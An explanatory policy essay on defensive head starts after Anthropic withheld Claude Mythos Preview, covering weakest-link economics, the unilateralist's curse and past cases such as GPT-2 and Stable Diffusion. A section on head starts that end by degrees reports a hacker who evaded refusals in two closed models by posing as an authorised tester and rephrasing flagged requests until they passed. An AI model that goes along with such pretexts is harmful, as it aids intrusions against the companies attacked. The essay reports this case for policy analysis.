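# Whether the least cautious frontier developer sets the length of any defensive head start

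## What a defensive head start is, and why one release can end it

A defensive head start is the time between when defenders of computer systems first have access to a new capability and when attackers first have practical access to an equivalent one. The idea became practically important in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an artificial intelligence (AI) model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to roughly fifty chosen organisations. Those organisations could search their own systems for flaws and repair them before criminals or hostile states had anything comparable. But Anthropic could not control when another developer would release an equally capable model, and many observers concluded that the least cautious developer would determine how long the head start lasted, whatever Anthropic did.

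### Flaws, exploits and repairs

All large programs contain mistakes. A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it to do something the system's owner does not allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about.

A patch is a repair for a software vulnerability. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how patching usually works. Someone reports the flaw to the software's maker, the maker publishes a patch, and everyone who runs the software then has to install it. Publishing the patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, which makes the patch gap, the time between a patch's publication and its installation, dangerous. At hospitals and public utilities, which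 cannot easily take machines offline, this gap can last for months or years. Meanwhile, attackers have become much faster. According to figures that IAPS cites, the average time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026.

A capability that finds flaws helps both defenders and attackers because they begin with the same work. A defender has to find a vulnerability before repairing it, and often has to write an exploit to prove that the flaw is serious. An attacker does the same work but keeps the flaw secret. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the access programme for Mythos Preview, gives this overlap as the central reason both for withholding the model and for giving it to defenders. Exploit writing is probably more worrying than finding flaws. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes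 that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, and that turning a flaw into an exploit has taken experts much time and effort. A model that does this quickly and easily removes a difficulty that had protected many unrepaired machines.

After a vulnerability is discovered, an attacker may need only one working exploit. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that a patch protects only once people have validated, maintained, rolled out and adopted it. Defenders want to start early because they have more steps to complete.

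### Closed models, open weights and vetted access

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets through training. The developer of a closed model keeps these numbers on its own servers, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service. This allows the developer to maintain safeguards. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, check who its customers are and ban some of them. It can also withdraw the model.

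An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access or recall the model. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can often undo it easily. AISI also lists benefits: users can run open models privately, adapt them, study them, and rely on them without fear that a provider will change or retire them.

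Between withholding a model and selling it to everyone, a developer can also choose vetted access, which gives only approved defenders the model's full hacking ability. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed three grades, Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default, based on how capable the model is and how mature and critical the defender is. The paper argued that developers tended to consider only how a capability might do harm, which left some defenders without tools they could have used safely. Project Glasswing combines vetted access with release restraint, meaning a developer's choice to delay, restrict or refuse the release of a model it has already built.

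### The claim that restraint only buys time

The strongest form of the claim is that once one developer has built such a model, others will build equivalents within months, and attackers need only one of them. On this view, attackers get the capability as soon as the first of these developers releases it, and the other developers' restraint makes no difference after that. Since that release is close, the argument goes, governments and companies should stop worrying about releases and put their effort into repairs.

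Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, comes closest to saying all of this. He calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants policy to prepare for a world where everyone runs a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) is a little more guarded in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*. He assumes that other leading developers are at most a few months behind Anthropic and open models less than a year, so any ban can only delay the problem briefly. Just Security adds that safeguards can work as a strategy only if every model with the dangerous ability has them, including Chinese open models. An earlier Lawfare article gave a legal reason to expect that some models won't have them. No safety mandate is in force, so precautions are voluntary, and nobody can count on other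 Western developers to match Anthropic's.

Anthropic accepts the premise. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. In April, Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for probing dangerous abilities, had spoken of 6, 12 or 24 months, according to WIRED's article *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*.

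The parties to this dispute largely agree that withholding will not work for long, but they disagree about what a short delay is worth. Anthropic takes the short delay as a reason to hurry the repairs. Schneier thinks the delay would be useful if societies used it for collective action, but doubts that any existing institution could organise this. A year before Mythos Preview, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner took a more hopeful view in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, which argued for making the most of "adaptation buffers", the intervals between when a capability is first known and when it spreads widely. Joshua Saxe starts from the same premise but argues against restraint in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that attackers will use open models that nobody monitors, so restrictions on closed models mostly fall on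 defenders, who outnumber attackers, own more computing power and control the software under attack.

### The arithmetic of a head start

Let *D* be the date on which defenders first get access to the capability. Let *R*ᵢ be the date on which developer *i* puts an equivalent model within attackers' reach, whether by releasing it, leaking it or losing it to a thief. The length of the head start is then

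*H* = min(*R*ᵢ) − *D*,

where min(*R*ᵢ) is the earliest of all the developers' dates. Each developer's date has two parts, the month in which it first has an equivalent model and the time for which it then holds that model back. An invented case with four developers shows how they combine. The leader gives defenders access in month 0.

| Developer | Has the model in month | Holds it back for | Within attackers' reach in month |
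|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the leader) | 0 | 12 months | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 months | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 month | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 0 months | 14 |

The head start lasts six months and ends when Developer 3 releases. It would still last six months if the leader held out for eighteen months instead of twelve, or if Developer 2 waited longer. If Developer 3 waits one more month, the head start grows to seven months, but waiting past month 9 adds nothing because Developer 2 releases then. A developer's delay lengthens the head start only if that developer would otherwise have released first, and only until the next developer's release date.

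Developer 4 shows no restraint, but it has no effect on the head start because it releases too late. The phrase "least cautious developer" is therefore slightly misleading. It has to mean the developer whose release first puts the capability within attackers' reach, whatever its motives. A company that holds its model back for half a year may fit that description better than a reckless one that is far behind. On that reading, the claim that the least cautious developer sets the head start is true by arithmetic. The open questions are how far away the earliest release date is and whether anyone can move it.

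The table also shows the difference between total and marginal value, which people tend to conflate when they argue about restraint. If the leader had published its model in month 0, there would have been no head start, so the total value of its restraint is six months. The marginal value, which is what one more month of withholding adds to the head start, is one month in each of the first six months and zero afterwards. Evidence that rivals have caught up is relevant to the marginal value, but it doesn't show that the restraint was pointless from the start. Likewise, even a long list of flaws that defenders repaired in the first six months doesn't justify withholding the model for a seventh.

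Much less of the debate concerns *D*, although moving *D* earlier lengthens a head start just as much as delaying its end. If a leader gives defenders access two months sooner, they gain two months that no rival can take away. But *D* is the date when the *first* defenders get access. A hospital outside the programme may have to wait until the capability is public, in which case it gets no head start. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced tools.

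*H* also does not measure safety directly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes three quantities that people often treat as one: the lag between the release dates of two comparable models, the time a given actor needs to obtain and use an adequate substitute, and when an attack or a repair is in place. A criminal group may need weeks after a download to arrange hardware and supporting software, so it may not be able to use the model until well after the release date. Theft could give it practical access months earlier.

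### Goods that depend on the smallest contribution

Economists have studied this structure since the early 1980s. The usual theory of public goods, meaning benefits that everyone shares whether or not they paid, assumed that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that for some goods only the largest contribution counts (best-shot), while for others the level everyone enjoys equals the smallest contribution (weakest-link). Hirshleifer (1985), a correction to that paper, writes the weakest-link rule as *X* = min *x*ᵢ, where *X* is the level everyone enjoys and *x*ᵢ is the contribution of member *i*. If *x*ᵢ is the number of months between *D* and developer *i*'s date, then *X* is the head start.

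Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer security. His picture is a city wall of uneven height, where the city's safety depends on the lowest stretch. With two parties, party *i* receives

*P*(min(*x*₁, *x*₂))·*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where *P* is the probability that the system holds, *v*ᵢ is what that is worth to the party, and *c*ᵢ is the cost of each unit of its effort. Each party has a level of effort beyond which more would cost it more than it gained, however much the other did. Up to that level, its best choice is to match the other party exactly. To go higher would cost money and leave the minimum where it was, so nobody gains by contributing more than the smallest contributor. The best result the two can reach without an agreement is the lower of their two levels, and the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost fixes it for both. Worse results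 can be stable as well: if each expects the other to do nothing, neither has a reason to start.

Weakest-link theory gives more reason to hope for restraint than its name suggests. Hirshleifer showed that people come closer to providing the ideal amount of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary public good. Nobody can rely on someone else's effort, because anyone who cuts their own contribution cuts the amount they receive. Laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule. Varian adds that parties who move in turn settle on the best of the stable outcomes, since whoever moves first can expect the other to follow. On this theory, a leading developer that publicly held back might lead its rivals to do the same.

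Unlike Hirshleifer's contributors, developers profit from releasing, and may profit most when the others hold back, which removes much of this comfort. Suppose two developers each value a month of head start at 3, and each forgoes 2 in revenue by waiting for that month. If both wait, each gains 1. If one releases, both lose the head start, so the one that waited loses 2 and the one that released ends at 0. Since 1 is better than 0, each will wait as long as it expects the other to. But if having the market to itself is worth an extra 2, a developer that releases alone gets 2 instead of 1, so both release, even though both would have been better off if both had waited. A closed model with good safeguards eases this conflict because its developer can sell it without giving attackers the full capability, an option the developer gives up if it publishes the weights.

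The number of parties also matters if their costs differ. In Varian's analysis, each added party then makes it more likely that one of them has a very high cost of effort, and that party sets the level for all. If all parties are alike, adding more changes nothing. His remedy is a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of due care and any party that falls below it pays for the others' losses. Extra caution from parties that already meet the standard would add nothing.

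### The unilateralist's curse

The same outcome can occur without greed. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can take some step alone. Each honestly estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is actually harmful, most will judge correctly and refrain, but the most optimistic member still decides whether it is taken.

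If each of *N* members independently has a chance *p* of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If each developer has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten, even though no individual developer is more careless. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which acting is clearly bad, with a net harm equal to the typical size of one member's error in judging its value. Even then, four members are enough to bring the chance of a mistaken action to about one half.

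A leader that does not know its rivals' release dates can also use the formula to estimate how much head start it gains by withholding. Suppose four rivals each have a 10% chance of releasing in any given month. The chance that all four are still holding back is 66% after one month, 28% after three and 8% after six. A leader planning in month 0 should therefore count its first month of withholding as worth about four fifths of a month of head start, and its fourth as worth a little under a quarter. But if three months pass and no rival has released, the next month is again worth about four fifths. On these assumptions, a leader does better to decide month by month than to promise a long delay or rule one out in advance.

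The formula's assumption that developers decide independently is a strong one, because they read the same test results, answer to some of the same governments and watch each other closely. If they all came to the same judgment, the chance of a release would stay at 10% however many developers there were. The actual chance is presumably between 10% and the formula's figure.

Bostrom and colleagues propose countering the unilateralist's curse with a principle of conformity, under which someone who could act alone should become less willing to do so. They might, for instance, defer to a majority vote among all who could act, or demand stronger evidence as the number of such people grows. A reply on LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse is not inevitable, because people who allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic of the group will act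 more cautiously. That is right, but it does little to help a careful leader, who cannot make that allowance on a rival's behalf.

The curse also assumes that release is harmful. If Saxe is right that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, the one developer willing to release provides a benefit that more cautious developers would have withheld. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with lone actors whom their contemporaries opposed, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a hard case for their principle. The formula gives the chance that somebody will release a model, but whether the release is harmful depends on what attackers and defenders then do with it.

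### Rivals whose dates depend on the leader

A leader can shift its rivals' dates, which the table above treats as fixed, by what it reveals or sells. According to Schneier, much of a model's hacking ability depends on its harness, the ordinary software that gives it tools and directs its work. He describes how, once Mythos Preview had shown what was possible, outside programmers rushed to build harnesses that would draw similar results from other models, and a company in Prague reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable results with a much smaller and cheaper model. Sales also allow distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Access programmes can leak too. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

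When rivals can learn a lot from a leader's released model, the rule that only the first releaser's delay counts no longer holds. Suppose a rival would finish an equivalent model on its own in month 10, but would need only four months once the leader's model is on sale to learn from, and would publish its weights at once. If the leader starts selling a well-guarded closed version in month 2, the head start ends in month 6. If it waits until month 4, the head start ends in month 8. The rival's release ends the head start in both cases, but the leader's two-month delay gives defenders two more months. Waiting past month 6 adds nothing, since the rival will finish on its own by month 10. If rivals gain little from copying, the simple rule is nearly right. A leader cannot avoid the problem by keeping quiet, because it has to tell defenders what the model can do before they can use it.

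### Head starts that end by degrees

A single date for attackers' access is also too precise when safeguards block only part of a capability. Uren recounts a case that the security firm OALABS Research pieced together from a hacker's files. The hacker, a young man in Addis Ababa with poor technical discipline, used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he was running an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he rephrased the request in milder terms and carried on. Uren's explanation, which seems right, is that legitimate testing and criminal hacking look alike to a model, which cannot determine the user's intent.

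Such safeguards slow attackers down and expose some of them, but leave others with most of what they wanted. Saxe expects serious attackers to mostly avoid closed models, because dedicated teams watch for abuse and block it. If he is right, even imperfect safeguards protect some of the head start. Skill also matters, because an expert with a good harness may get near-equivalent results from an older model months before a novice can get them from any model. Schneier thought the main novelty of Fable, the constrained version of Mythos that Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, was that it required much less expertise from its user. Defenders therefore have several head starts, a short one against experts and a longer one against everyone else. The release of an equivalent open-weight model comes closest to ending them all at once, though unskilled attackers may still need time to learn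 how to run it.

### Capabilities spread, and leaders move on

Even if every current developer kept its models private, others would eventually build equivalent ones, because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes this to cheaper hardware and better algorithms that need less computing. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same investment also buys better performance over time.

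This has two consequences, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance, so the richest developers move ahead as well. If a large developer, a middling company and an individual all start without some Capability X, the large developer gets there first, the company follows, and the individual can afford it last. By then the large developer has gone well beyond X. In practice the leaders may be further ahead than this, because they raise their spending faster than others and keep their best algorithms to themselves. Their lead can also end suddenly, since a published or stolen set of weights spares everyone else the cost of training.

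The number of developers whose dates enter the formula keeps growing, so restraint among today's few can only postpone the end of a head start. But the end of a head start on X need not end the defenders' advantage. When attackers get X, the leader may already have something stronger, and Pilz and colleagues suggest using it to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. On this view, defence relies on a succession of head starts, each beginning before the last one ends.

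Pilz and colleagues attach conditions to this. Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly mattered. On such tasks followers catch up with the leader, and the outcome depends on whether the capability inherently favours attack or defence, though the leader may still be able to run more copies of its model than anyone else. Software may be a favourable case for defenders, since a flaw they have found and repaired everywhere is useless to any attacker, however good the attacker's model. But a defender's stronger model does not protect a machine whose owner has not installed the patch, and by June 2026 Anthropic was already saying that the bottleneck was no longer finding flaws but checking, disclosing and patching them.

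## Earlier technologies that one developer withheld and another released

Before Mythos Preview, AI developers withheld several systems because they feared misuse, and in the best-known cases someone else soon released something similar. These cases provide dates for the head-start formula, but the comparison is imperfect because none of the withheld systems found flaws that a defender could repair. The intervals below run from the day a developer announced its system to the day the public could first use an equivalent one.

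### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, and it could continue almost any opening with a page of plausible prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the full size, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training code and the training data.

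OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce its GPT-2 results, but argued that its release strategy would limit how many organisations might do so at first. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August 2019. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the release of the full model to 5 November, after OpenAI had withheld it for 264 days.

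For the first six months, other developers mostly followed OpenAI's example. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had published a full-size version. Hugging Face, which distributes language software, had decided not to release its large model. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also held back the larger versions of Grover, a similar system.

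On 6 June 2019, a student named Connor Leahy announced that he had copied the full-size GPT-2 model, which OpenAI was withholding, and would publish his copy on 1 July unless somebody persuaded him not to. He had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on it, and a Google research programme had given him the computing power for training. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong discussion that quotes his essays at length, recounts that three OpenAI employees talked with him for an hour without changing his mind, but that Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, then persuaded him. Leahy still stood by most of his arguments for releasing GPT-2, but he had come to believe that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then. On 13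 June he announced that he would not publish the model.

Leahy's behaviour resembles the remedy that Bostrom and colleagues proposed for the unilateralist's curse, because he could have acted alone but consulted the others first and then gave way. However, he gave up very little. His copy was weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had published, and in *Addendum*, his own evaluation of the model, he admitted that he had let his training and test data mix. He also did not become a lasting opponent of open release. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, a collective whose models Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, counts among the most prominent fully open ones.

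Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released OpenGPT-2, a copy of GPT-2, on 22 August 2019, 189 days after OpenAI announced the original. Neither had worked on language models before. In a write-up also titled *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided, and reported that the copy predicted text about as well as the original on most test sets. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate, but that a great many people could do what they had done. They also argued that language models were the best available tool for recognising machine-written text.

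They also used material that the cautious developers had published. They took much of their code and many of their settings from Grover, and they used the text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models. OpenAI and Grover's developers had both withheld their largest models but released much of what someone needed to copy them.

By the formula, the GPT-2 interval was 189 days, and OpenAI's last 75 days of withholding added nothing to it. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the successful replications had made the withholding moot. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway. It acknowledged in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that larger models had come out since August, and explained that it wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. In May, however, it had published the 345-million-parameter version partly because many others could already train something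 as good.

OpenAI and its partners used the nine months mainly for research. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version half its size. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but thought a working system would probably need to catch 99.9%. OpenAI learned a good deal about the model during the delay, but the likely targets of spam and fake news ended up little better protected.

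By November 2019 OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not see every threat. Jack Clark, who ran its policy work at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, revisited the question in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that every misuse on the original list had since happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He thought OpenAI had gone wrong by imagining what an equally skilled and wealthy organisation would do with GPT-2, when hardly any such organisations existed. Misuse became common only once the tools were very easy to use. The GPT-2 case is therefore no test of whether a 189-day delay protects anyone, because the model was probably too weak to do much damage.

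Clark also suspects that the slow release backfired. He thinks people saw OpenAI departing from a norm of openness and wanted to prove it wrong, so they released more public copies than they would have if OpenAI had published the model. The full title of Gokaslan and Cohen's post, which ends "Because You Can Too", lends this some support. If he is right, a leading developer can bring its rivals' release dates forward by announcing that it is withholding something. But this is one participant's guess, and the groups that copied GPT-2 in the first six months and published nothing are some evidence against it. Clark's argument about cost is harder to dispute. He roughly estimates that a model that cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 cost $250 in 2024, so withholding it could not have kept it scarce for long.

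### DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2, which makes realistic pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company gave access gradually, starting with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users and then admitting 1,000 people a week. On 20 July, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced that the company would invite a million people from the waiting list. Google was stricter with Imagen, a comparable model that it described on 23 May. It published sample pictures but no code, model or public demonstration, citing possible misuse and the social biases in the training data.

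Two smaller companies moved faster. Midjourney opened its image service to everyone in mid-July 2022. Stability AI, a London start-up, planned its own short staged release of Stable Diffusion, with a hosted version first and the weights later, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. The company officially published them on 22 August, 138 days after DALL-E 2 was announced and 91 days after Imagen was. Anyone with a good home graphics card could then run the model and switch off its filter.

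OpenAI abolished the DALL-E 2 waiting list on 28 September 2022, 37 days after Stable Diffusion came out. It credited better filters and new ways of detecting misuse, and said safety concerns had dictated the slow pace, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022). A news story from the same week, *OpenAI removes DALL-E waitlist, allowing anyone to sign up, and tests API* (2022), noted the growing number of more accessible competitors, and one commenter quoted in *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) thought DALL-E had already "missed the boat". The timing suggests that competition played a part, but OpenAI had been widening access in steps since the spring and had invited its million users a month before Stable Diffusion's release. Competition probably brought the last step forward by weeks or months rather than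 causing it.

OpenAI also loosened only some of its restrictions. It kept the model on its own servers and left the filters running. Google hardly reacted at first. It let testers try a very limited form of Imagen in November 2022 and began offering the model to cloud customers during 2023.

The feared harm did follow in this case. Clark notes that abuse of synthetic images rose after Stable Diffusion came out and others built simple programs around it. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse imagery, reported finding nearly 3,000 AI-made images that broke British law on a single dark-web forum. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline. OpenAI had spent the interval improving DALL-E's filters, but unlike a software patch, these did nothing about images made with Stable Diffusion.

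### LaMDA and the first Claude

Google presented LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation, on 18 May 2021. It did not release the model, mainly because chatbots make false and offensive statements and Google's reputation depended on reliable answers. Two engineers behind its chatbot work, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had wanted a public release. They left that year to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022. By then Google was letting small groups try LaMDA in an app that allowed only a few kinds of conversation.

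Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research rather than releasing it. Unlike the other developers in this section, it worried less about what users might do with the model than about how competitors would respond. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023 that it did not want to speed up AI development by showing what the newest models could do.

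OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 561 days after Google had presented LaMDA, and a million people signed up within five days. In December Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. By January *The New York Times* had seen an internal presentation proposing to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept. Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, a week after Anthropic released Claude.

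Both companies dropped their restraint after a rival's release. Google became willing to accept more risk because it had a business to defend. Anthropic, by contrast, said the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed, so releasing it would no longer push the field forward much. A company that wanted to enter the market would also say this, and the dates alone don't show which motive Anthropic had.

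Google's fears soon proved justified. Bard made a false statement about a space telescope in its first advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Anthropic had hoped not to start a race, but other companies started one anyway. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the race might have started a few months sooner. It used those months for work such as constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, which it published in December 2022.

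Four of the withheld systems later became widely available on a definite date:

| Withheld system | Announced or built | First public equivalent | Interval | Developer's own wide release | Days after the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, 22 August 2019 | 189 days | 5 November 2019 | 75 |
| DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 138 days | 28 September 2022 | 37 |
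| LaMDA | 18 May 2021 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 561 days | 21 March 2023, as Bard | 111 |
| Claude | spring 2022 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 6 to 9 months | 14 March 2023 | 104 |

Choosing the equivalents involves some judgment, and counting Midjourney as DALL-E 2's equal, or Character.AI's chatbots as LaMDA's, would shorten the intervals. Most of the intervals are well under a year, as was the one in 2026 between Mythos Preview and the open-weight model GLM-5.3. In the last column, only OpenAI's 75-day wait in 2019 followed a timetable the developer had announced before the rival appeared. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time and lost little by waiting. In 2022 all three developers saw a potential market, and each opened its system within four months of the rival's release.

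### Face search

Developers withheld face search for much longer. The technology takes a photograph of a stranger and finds other pictures of the same person, often with a name attached. At a conference in May 2011, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built it and decided not to release it. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then withheld. Facebook used face recognition to suggest which friends appeared in a user's photographs, but it never let users look up strangers. It also withheld a 2017 prototype, a phone strapped to a cap that spoke the names of the people its wearer looked at, which the journalist Kashmir Hill reported on in *The New York Times* in September 2023.

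The first well-known public equivalent was FindFace, which the Russian company NTechLab launched in early 2016. It matched photographs to profiles on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. Two Polish programmers started PimEyes, which searches the open web, as a hobby in 2017, and it later became a business open to anyone who paid. Clearview AI, a New York start-up, copied more than three billion pictures from Facebook, YouTube and other sites and sold searches to the police. Hill revealed the company's existence in January 2020. By Clearview's own count, more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service in the previous year.

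After Google held back, nearly five years passed before the public had a comparable service, and about eight before American police forces widely adopted one. The delay lasted because few others tried. The companies with the most photographs and the best engineers had all declined, and anyone else would have had to copy pictures in breach of websites' rules and risk being sued. Meanwhile, published research made face recognition more accurate and much cheaper, the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, until a handful of programmers could build what had once required a company like Google. Restraint by a few large firms can therefore delay a technology for years, but only while the work remains too hard or too risky for small ones.

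Google and Facebook did not follow the newcomers. By the time of Hill's report in 2023, more than twelve years after Schmidt's remark, neither had offered the public a search for strangers' faces. In November 2021 Facebook even shut down its photo-tagging system and announced that it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. The two companies lost little by staying out, because Clearview sold to the police and took no business from them. The law also made face recognition expensive. Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois statute that requires consent to collect face data. This liability resembles the negligence rule that Varian proposed.

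The harm people had feared occurred. Within weeks of FindFace's launch, users were identifying women who had appeared in pornography and harassing them and their families. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid and held him for six days over thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, after a detective there relied on a match from Clearview.

Few people used the years of delay to prepare. The public kept posting photographs under real names, so each year of waiting made the later search engines more powerful. But regulators and courts could still act after the services appeared because each service had an owner they could reach, whereas nobody could impose terms on the people who had downloaded Stable Diffusion. Clearview, for example, agreed in a May 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union to stop selling access to its face database to most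 private companies in the United States.

### Restraint that never becomes public

The record contains too many cases in which restraint failed, because a decision not to release a technology often goes unreported, while a release makes news. Solaiman puts systems known only to a small group within the developer's organisation at the closed end of her scale of openness. Such a system can enter the record only if somebody discloses it. The public knows about Google's face search because Schmidt mentioned it, and Facebook's cap took six years to become public.

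Some publicly known cases attracted little attention. Clark's *Import AI 377* describes VALL-E 2, a Microsoft system that can imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Microsoft wrote up the system but did not release it. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did the same with its language model Gopher. Clark complained, in a remark Willison collected on his blog, about companies that build remarkable systems and then leave them locked in a data centre because they are afraid to use them.

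Developers do not always withhold systems out of caution, however. Solaiman found that the number of systems developers kept closed rose sharply after 2021, mostly at large companies, which have commercial as well as ethical reasons for secrecy. Withholding a system also may not keep the capability from attackers. Other firms were already selling voice cloning when Microsoft withheld VALL-E 2.

The invisible cases do not change the intervals in the table, but they do change the estimate of how likely any single rival is to release. The GPT-2 record is unusually complete because OpenAI asked around. At least six groups had copied the model without publishing a full-size version by 20 August 2019, and then Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs, OpenGPT-2. If they were a seventh group, about one copyist in seven had released by then. Someone who knew only of OpenGPT-2 might have supposed that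 everyone who could copy the model would publish it. If each rival has a one-in-seven chance of releasing and decides independently, the chance of at least one release is 66% with seven rivals and 27% with two.

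## Claude Mythos Preview and the American rivals that caught up

Mythos Preview differed from the systems that developers had previously withheld, because people with early access could use it to fix the software it could help attack. Before announcing the model on 7 April 2026, Anthropic had spent several weeks using it to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all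 of these flaws without human guidance.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into a partial exploit and then combine several of these into a complete attack. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that it reproduced a known flaw and wrote a working demonstration on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases.

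From the start, Anthropic wanted to offer models of Mythos Preview's class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, though it did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public. It planned to try these safeguards first on a weaker Opus model. Logan Graham told Axios that other companies would release models with similar capabilities in six to eighteen months. The earliest date in this estimate, as in the version WIRED reported, was October 2026.

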